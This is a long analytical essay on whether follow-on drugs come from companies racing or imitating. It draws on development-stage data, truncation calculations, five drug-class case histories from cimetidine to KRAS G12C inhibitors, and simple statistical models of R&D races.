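Crowding is therefore better evidence about the fifth or twentieth drug in a class than about the second. L.E.K. Consulting notes that companies often take a known target into a new disease. DiMasi and Paquette counted a drug as a follow-on only if it had the same main uses as the first, so many drugs aimed at popular targets would not qualify.

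L.E.K. Consulting attributes the crowding to the lower scientific risk of known targets, which sounds like the imitation account. But a count at one moment doesn't show whether a company chose its target before or after someone else had validated it. Over the same period, the number of new targets entering development fell from about 110 in 2020 to about 30 in 2024. Companies may not yet have disclosed some of the most recent targets, and L.E.K. sells advice to the companies it is urging to take more risks. Still, a drop of that size would mean fewer new classes in the 2030s.

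Chinese companies account for a growing share of this work. Schiller testified to the US Senate's health committee that these companies had almost 4,400 novel drugs in development in 2024, nearly double the number in 2021. Cheaper and faster trials could let them catch up with a leader even if they start late.

The best recent comparison, of cancer drugs, is in Friends of Cancer Research's *New Analysis Shows China Has Outpaced the U.S.* (2026). China's drug regulator approved 94 novel cancer drugs from 2020 to 2025 and the FDA approved 87, with China ahead in each of the last three years. But the FDA gave 30 drugs the world's first approval in their class, while the Chinese regulator gave six (Eglovitch, *Study*, 2026).

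The figures don't show that the other 88 Chinese approvals were fast followers, since some may be Western first-in-class drugs that reached China late. The comparison shows that China approves many cancer drugs and rarely approves the first of a class. It can't show how fast Chinese rivals follow, because Friends of Cancer Research did not measure the time between the first and second drugs of a class.

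It does show how separate the two markets are. Only 14 of the drugs won approval from both regulators in those six years, and the FDA approved them a median of 164 days earlier. According to Eglovitch, the FDA had not approved any of the six drugs that opened a class in China. All the American counts, from both Tufts and the FDA, measure the lag until the FDA approves a second drug. A rival sold only in China therefore doesn't end the lag in these counts, even if its maker finished developing it a few months after the leader.

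## Development records of the rivals

When the FDA approves the first drug in a class, a future rival may already be in its final trials, or its maker may not yet have found a molecule. To tell these cases apart, DiMasi and Paquette collected the dates on which follow-on drugs reached each stage of development. The table gives the share of these drugs that had reached each stage before the first approval in their class.

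| First drug approved | Synthesised | Human trials | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 48% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 83% | 67% |

Few rivals in classes opened in the 1960s had entered human trials before the first approval, whereas nearly all of those in classes opened in the late 1990s had, and two-thirds were in Phase III. DiMasi and Paquette concluded that companies were racing one another, not copying a drug that had already succeeded.

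Each percentage covers only the drugs with known dates. The 96%, for example, is 22 of 23 drugs, but the cohort had at least 34 follow-on drugs. Those 34 had known IND filing dates, and 85% of them had an IND filed before the first approval. Some of the rest may have started trials abroad, where a US filing isn't needed. The 1970s share is higher for Phase III than for Phase II because the two figures cover different sets of drugs.

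DiMasi and Paquette found that in a substantial number of recent cases, a follow-on drug had entered human trials before the drug that reached the market first in its class. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe describes a similar case among the DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Novartis had publicised its compound, vildagliptin, and seemed well ahead, but Merck had been working quietly on sitagliptin and got to market first.

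### Patents and the later records

Companies file for patents before they start trials. In *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, DiMasi and Faden (2011) examined patents and development histories for drug classes from the previous five decades, and again concluded that companies were racing. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, paid for part of the project, and DiMasi had consulted for drug companies and testified as an expert witness in lawsuits involving them.

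Tufts CSDD reported in 2009 that, for about half of the follow-on drugs, the maker had filed a patent before anyone had filed one for the first-in-class drug. This is roughly the share we would expect if the order of patenting were unrelated to the order of approval. But a patent can cover a large family of molecules, so an early filing doesn't prove that the company had already chosen the drug it later sold.

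The center's 2015 count covered more recent classes, those opened in 2005–2011. Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015) reports that by the time of the first approval, 90% of the follow-on drugs had entered human trials or had an IND, and 83% had reached Phase II. All had a patent application somewhere in the world, and 96% had one in the United States. Mezher adds that 57% had reached Phase III. DiMasi and Chakravarthy likewise found that a substantial majority of 79 later drugs had been in clinical development before the first approval.

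### How much of the rise comes from short observation

Truncation distorts these shares even more than it distorts the lag. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, found that drugs approved in 2010–2014 had spent a median of 8 years between their first human trial and approval, with a range of 4 to 20. DiMasi and Paquette followed the classes of 1995–98 for only five to nine years, so a rival that entered human trials after the first approval had little chance of reaching the market in time to be counted. Nearly all the rivals they could count had therefore entered trials before that approval, however many others started later.

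DiMasi and Paquette thought truncation was even less of a problem here than for the lag, because these classes already had several competitors and so offered little reward to another. That may be why few drugs arrive late, but a count over a short period would still miss those that do.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that rivals reach the market at a steady rate for as long as anyone counts them, and that each spends eight years in human trials. A rival was then in trials before the first approval only if it reached the market within eight years of it. In a class observed for W years, where W is at least eight, the share of such rivals is

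share = 8 / W

The share is 100% in a class observed for less than eight years. The table applies this to each cohort, which is observed until the end of 2003.

| First drug approved | Average years observed | Expected share in human trials | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 39 | 21% | 17% |
| 1970s | 29 | 28% | 27% |
| 1980–84 | 21.5 | 37% | 50% |
| 1985–89 | 16.5 | 48% | 67% |
| 1990–94 | 11.5 | 70% | 92% |
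| 1995–98 | 7 | 98% | 96% |

The expected share climbs from 21% to 98% even though companies in this example never change their behaviour. The 96% for the late 1990s is therefore almost no evidence that real companies changed theirs. Replacing the eight years with the average of 7.3 years cited in GaBI Online's *Effect of patent filing and initiation of clinical trials on market exclusivity* lowers the expected shares by no more than about six percentage points.

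The classes of the 1970s and of 1985–89 make a better comparison. Even the youngest of them had 14 years to gain rivals, so a company that started human trials after the first approval usually had time to finish. Between these cohorts the actual share rose by 40 points, from 27% to 67%, while the expected share rose by 20. On these assumptions, about half of the rise is real. Rivals may stop coming after about 15 years, once the first drug loses its patents. If so, further observation would add few late starters, and the real part of the rise would be larger.

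Counting classes instead of drugs gives a similar answer. In 36% of the 1970s classes and 80% of the 1985–89 classes, at least one follow-on drug was in human trials before the first drug was approved. Three of the eleven 1970s classes had no rival for more than 14 years. Excluding them would raise the 36% to 50% at most.

The 2015 figures are also lower for classes with a longer record. Mezher gives the share of follow-on drugs in human trials as 66% for classes opened in 1998–2011 and 90% for 2005–2011 alone. The share for 1998–2004 must therefore be below 66%, and would be about 42% if each period supplied half of the follow-on drugs. The older classes had had at least nine years to gain rivals, compared with about three for the newest. The 42% estimate is well below the 67% for 1985–89, which fits the longer waits the center found for classes opened in 1998–2004, although its definitions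 of a class may have changed between counts.

The number of rivals in Phase III is the best evidence for a real change, because truncation hardly affects it. At average stage lengths, a drug in Phase III reaches the market within about 4.6 years, and DiMasi and Paquette followed every class for at least five. Their percentages imply that only four rivals were in Phase III before the first approval in classes opened from 1960 to 1979, compared with 36 in classes opened during the shorter period from 1985 to 1998. Missing dates are unlikely to explain the difference, since they are more common in the later cohorts. Close competition therefore became far more frequent, although the shares exaggerate how completely it replaced rivals that started later.

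### Shared science or a quick response

A rival may have started early because it worked independently from the same published science, or because it responded quickly to another company's patents, papers or early trials. DiMasi and Faden's definition of a race covers both cases. In a passage that Miller quotes approvingly in an essay for the Hoover Institution, they describe several companies pursuing similar drugs "before any drug in the class obtains regulatory marketing approval". But a rival may learn at proof of concept, years before approval, that the leader's drug works. If it starts then, it is copying a success but still counts as a racer under this definition.

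The Phase III figures make this less likely for many of the rivals. If each stage takes the average time, a leader completes Phase II about 4.6 years before its approval. A rival entering Phase III when the leader is approved began human trials about 5.9 years earlier, before the leader had its proof of concept, and its maker must have chosen the target even earlier. Some of the 36 rivals may have been developed faster than average, but most of their makers had probably committed to them while the leader's drug could still easily have failed.

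These rivals could still have taken the idea from the leader. According to IQVIA, a health-data company, new drugs launched in the United States from 1996 to 2015 reached the market an average of 12.8 years after the patent filing. If a patent office published the leader's application after 18 months, a competitor could read it about 11 years before the leader's launch. If discovery and preclinical work took 5.5 years, the competitor would enter human trials almost six years before the leader's launch and could be ready for Phase III by the time of that launch. So a company could copy an idea from the leader's patent and still look like an independent competitor in the Tufts records.

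*Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside* notes that the first leads for a follow-on drug often come from someone else's patent application. Half of follow-on drugs have an earlier patent than the first drug in their class, so they can't have begun this way, although their makers could have learned of the first drug's development from a paper or a conference. For the other half, the order of patents is consistent with either copying or independent development.

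DiMasi favours shared science as an explanation. He told Pharmalot, in *Many ‘me-too’ drugs didn’t start off that way*, that science often leads companies to the same area at more or less the same time. The 2004 paper suggests that this became more common because companies had moved from screening compounds at random towards designing drugs for a known target, and so depended more on the same scientific networks. A discovery about a target could then prompt several companies to start work at once.

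Lowe's account includes both explanations. In a passage quoted in Community Catalyst's *Pacing and the pipeline*, he writes that when an idea becomes plausible, companies start on it at roughly the same time, or at the latest when they hear that a competitor is working on it, long before anyone knows whether it will succeed. He adds that in every class introduced since he entered the industry in 1989, someone had synthesised at least one follow-on drug before the first approval. This is one chemist's experience, but it agrees with the 2004 figures for synthesis.

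To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know when each company chose its target and what its scientists had read or heard by then. The first human trial comes too late for that, and even a patent comes after some of the work. A count of development stages can show that a rival started before the leader had succeeded, but not that it would have started without the leader.

### Mature science and development time

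McNamee and colleagues offer some evidence on what companies might be responding to when they start together. They studied 138 drugs that the FDA approved in 2010–2014 and counted the scientific papers about each drug's target over time. For 102 of the drugs, the counts followed an S-shaped curve:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the total number of papers by year t, L is the limit that N approaches, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth phase. The initiation point, where growth in log N speeds up most sharply, is 1.32/r years before the midpoint. The established point, where that growth slows most sharply, is 1.32/r years after. McNamee and colleagues treat the established point as a sign that researchers have answered many of the main questions about a target.

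The median initiation point was in 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 to the first human trial and 36 to approval. None of the drugs won approval before its target was established, and more than 70% entered human trials only after that point. If a target takes decades of largely public research to become usable, several companies may well notice at about the same time that it is ready. The study did not test this directly, because it did not record when each company began work on a target.

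Drugs that entered human trials before the established point took an average of 11.5 years to reach approval, and those that entered afterwards took 8.5. This could help a late starter. If the leader begins before the science has matured and takes 11.5 years, a rival that begins three years later and takes 8.5 finishes at the same time:

lag = 3 + (8.5 − 11.5) = 0 years

A short lag is thus possible even when the rival started years behind.

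But the three-year difference comes partly from how the study chose its drugs. All of them won approval in 2010–2014, and the median target became established in about 2000. If a target became established in 2000, any drug in the sample that entered trials before then must have taken at least ten years to win approval, because the sample excludes drugs approved before 2010. The study also leaves out drugs that failed, so it can't show how often companies that started early ended up without an approved drug.

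McNamee and colleagues also compared first-in-class drugs with follow-on drugs. The first-in-class drugs spent an average of 9.8 years in clinical development and the follow-on drugs 8.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups mostly came from different classes, so the study did not compare leaders with their own rivals. Still, it gives little reason to think that a late starter can save several years just because another company went first. Lowe likewise thinks that entering an existing class saves little in development costs.

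### The critics' case

The physician Marcia Angell, a former editor in chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described rival drugs as imitations in a Los Angeles Times interview, *She turns her pen on drug makers*, using statins as her example. She said that Mevacor, approved in 1987, was an innovative drug, and that other companies then began creating their own statins to profit from a very lucrative market.

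The FDA approved Pravachol, the first rival to Mevacor, 4.2 years after Mevacor. Human trials alone usually take about twice that long, so Pravachol's maker almost certainly had it in development before Mevacor went on sale. A later start is more plausible for drugs that arrive ten or fifteen years after the first, as many did in classes opened in the 1960s and 1970s.

DiMasi argues that a company seldom profits from starting work on a rival after the first drug is approved, because cheap generic copies of the first drug reach the market soon after the rival does. DiMasi and Paquette note that a 1984 law made it easier for generics to enter the American market. Companies therefore had more reason to hurry from the late 1980s on, when the number of rivals in Phase III rose.

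Pharmalot's reporter raised a better objection. If a drug is only in Phase I when the leader wins approval, most of its trials are still ahead, and the company may continue them to benefit from the leader's success. In the 2005–2011 classes, 90% of follow-on drugs had at least reached Phase I or filed an IND by the first approval, but only 57% had reached Phase III. For about a third of them, the company began its largest trials knowing that a similar drug was already on the market. It may have started development without proof that this kind of drug would work, and continued because the leader had provided that proof.

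The records can't show how often this happened, because they include only the rivals that reached the market. Some companies may have given up when the leader won approval, and others may have stopped because the leader's drug failed and discredited the whole idea. The records also leave out any class in which every drug failed.

Angell's main complaint doesn't depend on when companies start developing their drugs. She argues that there is little evidence that later drugs in a class are better than the first, because the FDA doesn't require companies to compare them. If she is right, two companies that raced each other from the beginning could still spend a lot of money on nearly the same medicine. DiMasi and Paquette say that the distinction between breakthrough and "me-too" drugs is usually not very meaningful, but their dates don't fully support that claim. The dates are evidence that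 many rivals were not late copies, but they have no bearing on whether patients needed another drug of the same kind.

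## Five drug classes traced date by date

The history of a single drug class sometimes shows why a rival's maker chose its target, which development records can't show. In the five classes below, the first rival arrived between one month and almost six years after the first drug. The lag was 1.5 years or less where both companies started from the same published discovery. It was more than five years in the two classes where the first company was already well ahead when the key evidence became public.

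### Cimetidine and ranitidine

In 1964 Smith Kline & French (SK&F) began a search in Britain for a drug to reduce stomach acid, with the pharmacologist James Black in charge of biological testing. The antihistamines of the time didn't stop histamine from stimulating acid, so Black suspected there was a second kind of histamine receptor. According to the American Chemical Society's *Tagamet*, the team had made about 200 compounds by 1968 without finding one that blocked this effect. More sensitive tests then showed that one of the compounds did block it slightly, and the team spent two more years developing it into burimamide.

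Black and his colleagues reported burimamide in *Nature* in April 1972. They proposed the name H2 for the new receptor that year (Aronson, 2020, *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology*). Burimamide did not work by mouth. Its successor, metiamide, healed ulcers within three weeks in trials that began in 1973, but it caused a blood disorder in some patients. SK&F replaced the suspected part of the molecule to make cimetidine, which it launched as Tagamet in November 1976. The FDA approved the drug in August 1977.

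The rival came from Allen & Hanburys, part of the British company Glaxo. Its research director, David Jack, knew that Black was working on histamine but doubted that the body used histamine to control acid. His own team was trying to block gastrin, a hormone that also stimulates acid. In Oxford Brookes University's *Sir David Jack CBE FRS FRSE in interview with Dr Max Blythe* (2011), he describes going to a lecture in about November 1972 where Black reported that burimamide had reduced a volunteer's acid response to histamine and to a synthetic form of gastrin. The next day Jack told his team to forget gastrin and work on histamine.

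Jack gave this interview 25 years later, and at one point he mistakenly attributes the blood disorder caused by metiamide to burimamide. But *The Rise and Fall of Ranitidine Hydrochloride* (Cunningham, 2025), which draws partly on a history by one of Glaxo's chemists, also traces the switch to that lecture.

Glaxo's first active compound was no better than burimamide, and by 1976 the company had only three chemists on the project and was thinking of dropping it because cimetidine was about to reach the market. The chemists then tried a different ring structure and found ranitidine. As Cunningham explains, they also benefited from SK&F's setback, because they removed the chemical group associated with metiamide's blood disorder before testing their own drug in patients. The first published tests of ranitidine in people appeared in 1979. According to *Beyond acid suppression*, it entered medical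 use in 1981, and the FDA approved it as Zantac in June 1983.

So Glaxo was responding to a competitor whose product was still unproven. It changed course almost five years before the FDA approved Tagamet, when SK&F had not yet begun the metiamide trials. Glaxo started about eight years after SK&F and finished 5.8 years after it, so it needed roughly two and a half years less. Jack said this project was much easier than blocking gastrin because Black had already shown that this one could be done.

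Ranitidine entered human trials after the leader's proof of concept and got through them faster. The lag alone would have been misleading, because it is consistent with trials starting at the proof of concept.

### Sildenafil and vardenafil

Viagra (sildenafil) blocks PDE5, an enzyme that breaks down cGMP, a messenger molecule that relaxes the muscle around blood vessels. Nitric oxide makes the body produce cGMP, and blocking PDE5 prolongs the effect. *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors in cardiovascular disease* (Tzoumas, Farrah and colleagues, 2020) dates Pfizer's laboratory work to 1986 and its first human trials to 1991. Pfizer wanted a drug for angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart.

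Tzoumas and colleagues repeat the usual account, in which volunteers in these trials unexpectedly reported erections. *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors* calls the discovery serendipitous. If Pfizer got the idea this way, its rivals had little reason to start until they heard about the effect.

Pfizer's internal papers, disclosed in a patent case, give a different order of events. In January 1992 a paper by the urologist Jacob Rajfer and his colleagues reported that nitric oxide relaxed penile tissue from impotent men and that zaprinast, an older PDE5 inhibitor, strengthened the effect. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Eli Lilly and Company v Pfizer Overseas Pharmaceuticals* (2005), Pfizer's head of discovery in Britain immediately sent the paper to his managers and asked whether they should try sildenafil in impotence and whether the trials had shown any beneficial side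 effects. A colleague replied that the team overseeing the drug had received no such reports, but he would check again.

The judge concluded that Pfizer had changed direction because of Rajfer's paper and not by accident. An obvious idea can't support a patent, so Pfizer needed its discovery to look surprising, while Eli Lilly, which sold a rival drug, needed it to look obvious. A single judge made the decision, and Pfizer appealed. But the notes from 1992 are better evidence than later recollections, and they don't rule out that reports of erections encouraged Pfizer afterwards.

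Other companies could read the same research. In April 1993 an industry journal published a review that recommended designing PDE5 inhibitors for impotence, among other uses. The next month, one of Pfizer's inventors wrote that "this utility is no longer inventive". By November 1993 Pfizer had early Phase II evidence that sildenafil worked.

At least one rival was in human trials more than two years before the FDA approved Viagra in March 1998. BioCentury's *PDE5* (November 1995) reported that the biotechnology company ICOS and its partner Glaxo Wellcome had begun Phase I trials of a PDE5 inhibitor for heart failure, angina and erectile dysfunction. This drug became Cialis (tadalafil). ICOS may have got the idea from published science, but Pfizer's patent application may also have helped. Pfizer filed it in June 1993, and applications are usually published after 18 months, so it would have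 become public about a year before ICOS's trial.

Bayer's Levitra (vardenafil) was the first rival to Viagra to reach the American market. In *Bayer files applications for Vardenafil in United States and Mexico* (2001), the company said it had taken 47 months to go from the start of preclinical testing to its application in September 2001. Preclinical testing must have begun around October 1997, five months before Viagra's approval but after Pfizer had published its first results in patients. Bayer was probably responding to Pfizer's proof of concept, although it must have found its molecule before testing began and could have chosen the target before Pfizer's results appeared.

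The lag was still 5.4 years, mainly because Pfizer already had a suitable drug in human trials when Rajfer's paper came out. ICOS began its human trials about four years after Pfizer, and according to BioCentury's *Icos chronicles* it started Phase III in erectile dysfunction only in October 1999. Some companies had other priorities. Wellcome, for example, concentrated on how the body produces nitric oxide because that was its expertise and others were already working on PDE inhibitors.

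The FDA caused some of the delay. DW's *Launch of Bayer Impotence Drug Delayed* reported that the agency wanted more studies of vardenafil (Levitra), which pushed the launch from late 2002 into 2003. Cialis won European approval in November 2002 (Rotella, 2003, *Tadalafil Lilly ICOS*), nine months before the FDA approved Levitra.

Pfizer also had a patent on using PDE5 inhibitors to treat impotence. A British judge struck it down in November 2000. The Irish Times' *Pfizer loses its exclusive patent in Viagra case* reports that the patent was ruled obvious because the groundbreaking research was already public. Pfizer kept its separate patent on sildenafil, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer Loses Ruling in Britain on Viagra* notes, but that patent did not cover a rival's molecule. ICOS and Lilly had started Phase III a year before the ruling, despite the broader patent.

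### Celecoxib and rofecoxib

Aspirin and ibuprofen relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that helps make the substances behind pain and inflammation. They can also damage the stomach, because some of those substances protect its lining. In 1991 Daniel Simmons's team at Brigham Young University and Harvey Herschman's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently reported the gene for a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, which appears mainly where there is inflammation. A drug that blocked only COX-2 might therefore relieve pain without damaging the stomach.

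Part of the evidence for the target was already decades old, since millions of people had taken drugs that blocked both forms of COX. The new question was whether a drug could block only one of them. Companies also had a compound to start from. In 1990 DuPont had described DuP-697, an anti-inflammatory that was unusually gentle on the stomach and later proved to act mainly on COX-2. Chemists at both Searle and Merck used it as a model.

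Merck and Searle developed their drugs at almost the same time. Merck filed a patent application covering rofecoxib (Vioxx) in June 1993, and Searle filed one covering celecoxib (Celebrex) that November. Both drugs were in human trials by the mid-1990s. Searle applied to the FDA in June 1998, and Merck applied that November, five weeks before the agency approved Celebrex. Each review took about six months, so the lag of 0.4 years between the two approvals came from the gap between the applications.

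The discovery of the second enzyme prompted both companies to start work, though it did not reach them only through journals. Searle's parent company, Monsanto, had employed scientists who were already looking for such an enzyme, and in 1991 it signed a research agreement with Simmons. Brigham Young University later sued, alleging that Monsanto had misused Simmons's work, and Pfizer, which by then owned Searle, settled for $450 million in 2012. Searle may therefore have had a small head start, far shorter than the years-long leads of SK&F and Pfizer.

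### Alirocumab and evolocumab

PCSK9 is a protein that causes liver cells to destroy their LDL receptors, which remove LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 a French-led team found mutations in the PCSK9 gene in families with very high cholesterol. The mutations made the protein more active, which suggested that blocking it would lower cholesterol.

Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and their colleagues in Dallas then looked for people with the opposite mutation. In 2005 they reported that about 2% of the Black people they studied had a variant that disabled one copy of the gene, and that these carriers had about 40% lower LDL cholesterol. In March 2006 the team published a 15-year study in which Black participants with such variants had 28% lower LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without. The carriers were otherwise healthy, so a drug with the same effect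 seemed likely to be useful and safe.

This evidence was as close to a human trial as genetics can provide, and every company could read it. Amgen developed one antibody that binds to PCSK9, and Regeneron and Sanofi together developed another. Both were in human trials by 2010. The first full reports from those trials appeared in 2012, so neither side could have been waiting for the other's results.

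Amgen applied to the FDA for approval of Repatha (evolocumab) in August 2014, about three months before Regeneron and Sanofi applied for Praluent (alirocumab). But Regeneron and Sanofi had paid $67.5 million for a priority review voucher, a transferable right to a faster review, which another company had earned by developing a drug for a rare childhood disease. Largely because of that faster review, Praluent became the first drug in the class to be approved in the US, on 24 July 2015. The FDA approved Repatha on 27 August. In Europe, Repatha was approved about two months before Praluent.

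### Sotorasib and adagrasib

KRAS is a protein that helps control cell growth. Scientists first found mutated forms of it in human tumours in 1982, and many studies confirmed that these mutations drive cancer. For the next three decades nobody could make a drug that blocked KRAS, because its surface is smooth, with no obvious place for a drug to attach, and it binds its natural binding partner, GTP, too tightly for most drugs to displace.

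In November 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, published a way to target KRAS with the G12C mutation, which is common in lung cancer and puts a reactive amino acid, cysteine, at position 12 of the protein. The team screened for small molecules that would attach to this cysteine and found that some opened a pocket that earlier structures had not revealed. Healthy KRAS has no cysteine at that position, so a drug of this kind could spare normal cells.

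The link between KRAS mutations and cancer had been public for 30 years, but companies couldn't do much with it until they knew that a drug could bind to the mutant protein. Amgen gave its drug, sotorasib, to the first patient in August 2018, and Mirati Therapeutics followed with adagrasib in January 2019. Amgen presented its first results in patients in June 2019, so Mirati had started its trial before anyone knew whether such a drug worked in people.

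The FDA approved Amgen's sotorasib in May 2021 and Mirati's adagrasib 1.5 years later, in December 2022. Mirati started later, which accounts for about five months of the gap. Its trials also took about seven months longer than Amgen's to produce an application. The FDA then took about a year to review Mirati's application, compared with a little over five months for Amgen's.

Shokat had co-founded a company, Araxes, to develop his discovery. Its drug entered trials with Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the companies stopped after treating ten patients. Eli Lilly abandoned its first KRAS G12C drug because of toxicity. At least four companies had acted on the discovery, but a list of approved drugs includes products from only two of them, neither of which is Araxes.

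### The five classes compared

Each interval in the table starts with the first publication that gave outside companies a specific reason to expect a drug against the target to work. For KRAS G12C, this is the paper that described the binding pocket, because the target's link with cancer was already clear.

| Class | Public evidence | Years from evidence to first approval | Years from first to second approval |
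|---|---|---|---|
| H2-antagonists | Burimamide, April 1972 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| PDE5 inhibitors | Rajfer's paper, January 1992 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| COX-2 inhibitors | Second enzyme, April 1991 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| PCSK9 antibodies | Heart disease study, March 2006 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| KRAS G12C inhibitors | Binding pocket, November 2013 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Across all five classes, the longer the evidence had been public before the first approval, the sooner the second drug followed. We would expect this if a publication settles a doubt that every company shares, so that several start at about the same time.

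The age of the evidence explains only part of the difference in lags. In the first two classes, the leaders reached the market about 2.4 years sooner after publication than the leaders in the other three, because SK&F and Pfizer had already been working for years. Their rivals also took about 2.5 years longer than rivals in the other three. Glaxo nearly dropped its project, and Bayer did not begin preclinical testing until more than five years after Rajfer's paper, even though publication gave it the chance to start earlier. So about half of the difference comes from the leaders' head start and half from slower rivals.

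A general speedup in the industry can't explain the contrast either. By DiMasi and Paquette's dates, Viagra and Celebrex both started their classes in 1998, but Viagra's first rival arrived after 5.4 years and Celebrex's within five months.

The pattern depends on the choice of starting dates. Counting PCSK9 from the first family study in 2003 would lengthen its first interval to 12.1 years and fit the pattern even better. But COX-2 could also be counted as validated in 1994, when researchers showed in animals that blocking it alone reduced inflammation without causing ulcers. Its first interval would then be less than five years, the shortest in the table, and the pattern would break.

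These five chosen cases can illustrate how public evidence shortens the lag before a rival drug appears, but they can't show how often it does. The classes are famous and well documented, and all of them gained a rival. Measuring that frequency would require the same dates for every class in a period, including those with only one drug.

Rituxan, the cancer antibody against CD20, doesn't fit the pattern in the table. In 1987, ten years before the FDA approved Rituxan, researchers reported that an earlier antibody to CD20 had shrunk a patient's lymphoma. No rival followed Rituxan for more than four years, even on the broadest definition of the class, though the pattern would predict a quick one after such early evidence.

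## Models of why parallel work shortens the lag

Searle and Merck each spent years on their painkillers after the same discovery, but most of that time overlapped, so the lag was less than five months. A simple formula for each account of the lag shows why parallel work shortens it.

Under imitation, the clock starts when the first drug succeeds:

lag = time to notice the success + development time

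In a race, the firms are already at work when the first drug succeeds:

lag = second-earliest finishing time − earliest finishing time

### The gap between the two fastest

The wait for the first rival ends when the fastest imitator finishes, so having more imitators shortens it, but not by much. Suppose that their development times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 10.5 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, so that about two-thirds of drugs take between 8.5 and 12.5 years. The fastest of ten imitators would still take 7.4 years on average.

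In a race, the average development time doesn't affect the lag. If regulators demanded longer trials and every firm needed three more years, every firm would finish three years later and the lag would stay the same. The lag depends only on how many firms finish and how spread out their finishing times are.

| Firms that finish | Average lag | With s = 2 years | With s = 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
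| 2 | 1.13s | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 3 | 0.85s | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 0.67s | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 0.54s | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

The multipliers come from *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a table of the average positions of ranked draws from a bell curve. The table's value for three draws is a misprint; the correct value, 0.85, is in CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/eorder*. Each extra finisher narrows the average gap between the two fastest by less than the one before, and going from two finishers to ten only halves it.

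The larger value of s matches the spread among recent drugs without an expedited programme, the middle half of which took between 6.5 and 11.4 years. Those drugs treated many different diseases, so two drugs of the same class, tested on similar patients, should differ less. On the other hand, s also has to cover differences in when the firms started. If start dates and development times vary independently,

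s = √(s_start² + s_development²)

and two years of spread in each gives an s of 2.8 years.

The mean wait for classes opened in 1995–98 was 1.8 years, about what the table gives for three finishers with an s of 2 years, or for ten with an s of 3.6 years. A race can therefore produce waits this short, but the match is only weak evidence that one did, because nobody has measured s within drug classes. Median waits should be somewhat shorter than these means, which a few long gaps pull up. With two finishers, the median gap is 0.95 times s.

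### Races without memory

Economists usually model such races differently. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes n identical firms that each pay once for a research project with a random completion date. The first to finish takes the whole prize. Every unfinished project succeeds at the same constant rate, h, so a firm's chance of finishing in the coming year doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. The average wait for the first success is 1/(nh).

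Loury's race ends there, but in a drug class the other firms can carry on. There are n − 1 of them, each with the same chance per year as on its first day, so

average lag = 1/((n − 1)h)

If each firm alone would take 10 years on average to succeed (h = 0.1), the average lag is 10 years with two firms, 5 with three, 2.5 with five and 1.1 with ten. In Loury's model, each firm spends less on research as the number of rivals grows, which lowers h. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending. The lag therefore shrinks too, though by less than it would if h stayed fixed.

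An increase from two firms to ten would thus cut the lag from 10 years to 1.1, close to the fall from 10.2 to 1.2 that DiMasi and Paquette found. But the memoryless model fits drugs badly, because real development times vary far less than it predicts. If development times were memoryless with the same median as the real ones, 8.3 years, a quarter of drugs would take less than 3.4 years to develop and a quarter would take more than 16.6.

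In the model, a firm that has worked for nine years is also no closer to success than one that starts today. A given number of rivals would therefore take just as long to produce the second drug whether they had worked alongside the leader or started on the day it succeeded. Parallel work shortens the lag only if past work brings a firm closer to finishing, as it does when a drug has already passed Phase II.

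Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, added this missing memory. In his model a firm's success rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current research effort and z is the knowledge it has built up. The numbers λ and γ set how much each contributes, and ψ sets how quickly the value of extra knowledge rises. If γ is zero, knowledge has no effect and the model reduces to a memoryless one. Knowledge can also fade, for instance when experienced staff leave.

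### When some of the drugs fail

All of these formulas assume that a second drug eventually succeeds. Most drugs fail, and the chance of a second success depends heavily on whether they fail for the same reason.

Take the earlier example of ten companies on one target, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. That leaves 26% for two or more successes. At least one succeeds in 65% of cases, so the chance that a first success is followed by a second is

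0.264 / 0.651 = 41%

Now suppose that the companies share one large uncertainty. The target works with a probability of 20%, and if it works, each drug succeeds half the time. Each programme still has a 10% chance of success (0.2 × 0.5). If the target doesn't work, there is no first success, so only the cases in which it works matter. In those, the chance that all ten drugs fail is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or 1%. The chance of a second success after a first is then

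0.989 / 0.999 = 99%

In both examples, ten programmes produce one approved drug on average. With independent risks, 65% of targets yield at least one drug, and these targets average 1.5 drugs each. With the shared risk, only 20% of targets yield any, but they average five each.

Before any results, each company has a 10% chance of success in both examples. In the second example, one success proves that the shared target works and raises every other company's chance to 50%. This is what validation of a shared target means formally. One failure in that example lowers the others' chances from 10% to about 6%. In the first example, one success leaves the others' chances at 10%, because it reveals nothing about their drugs.

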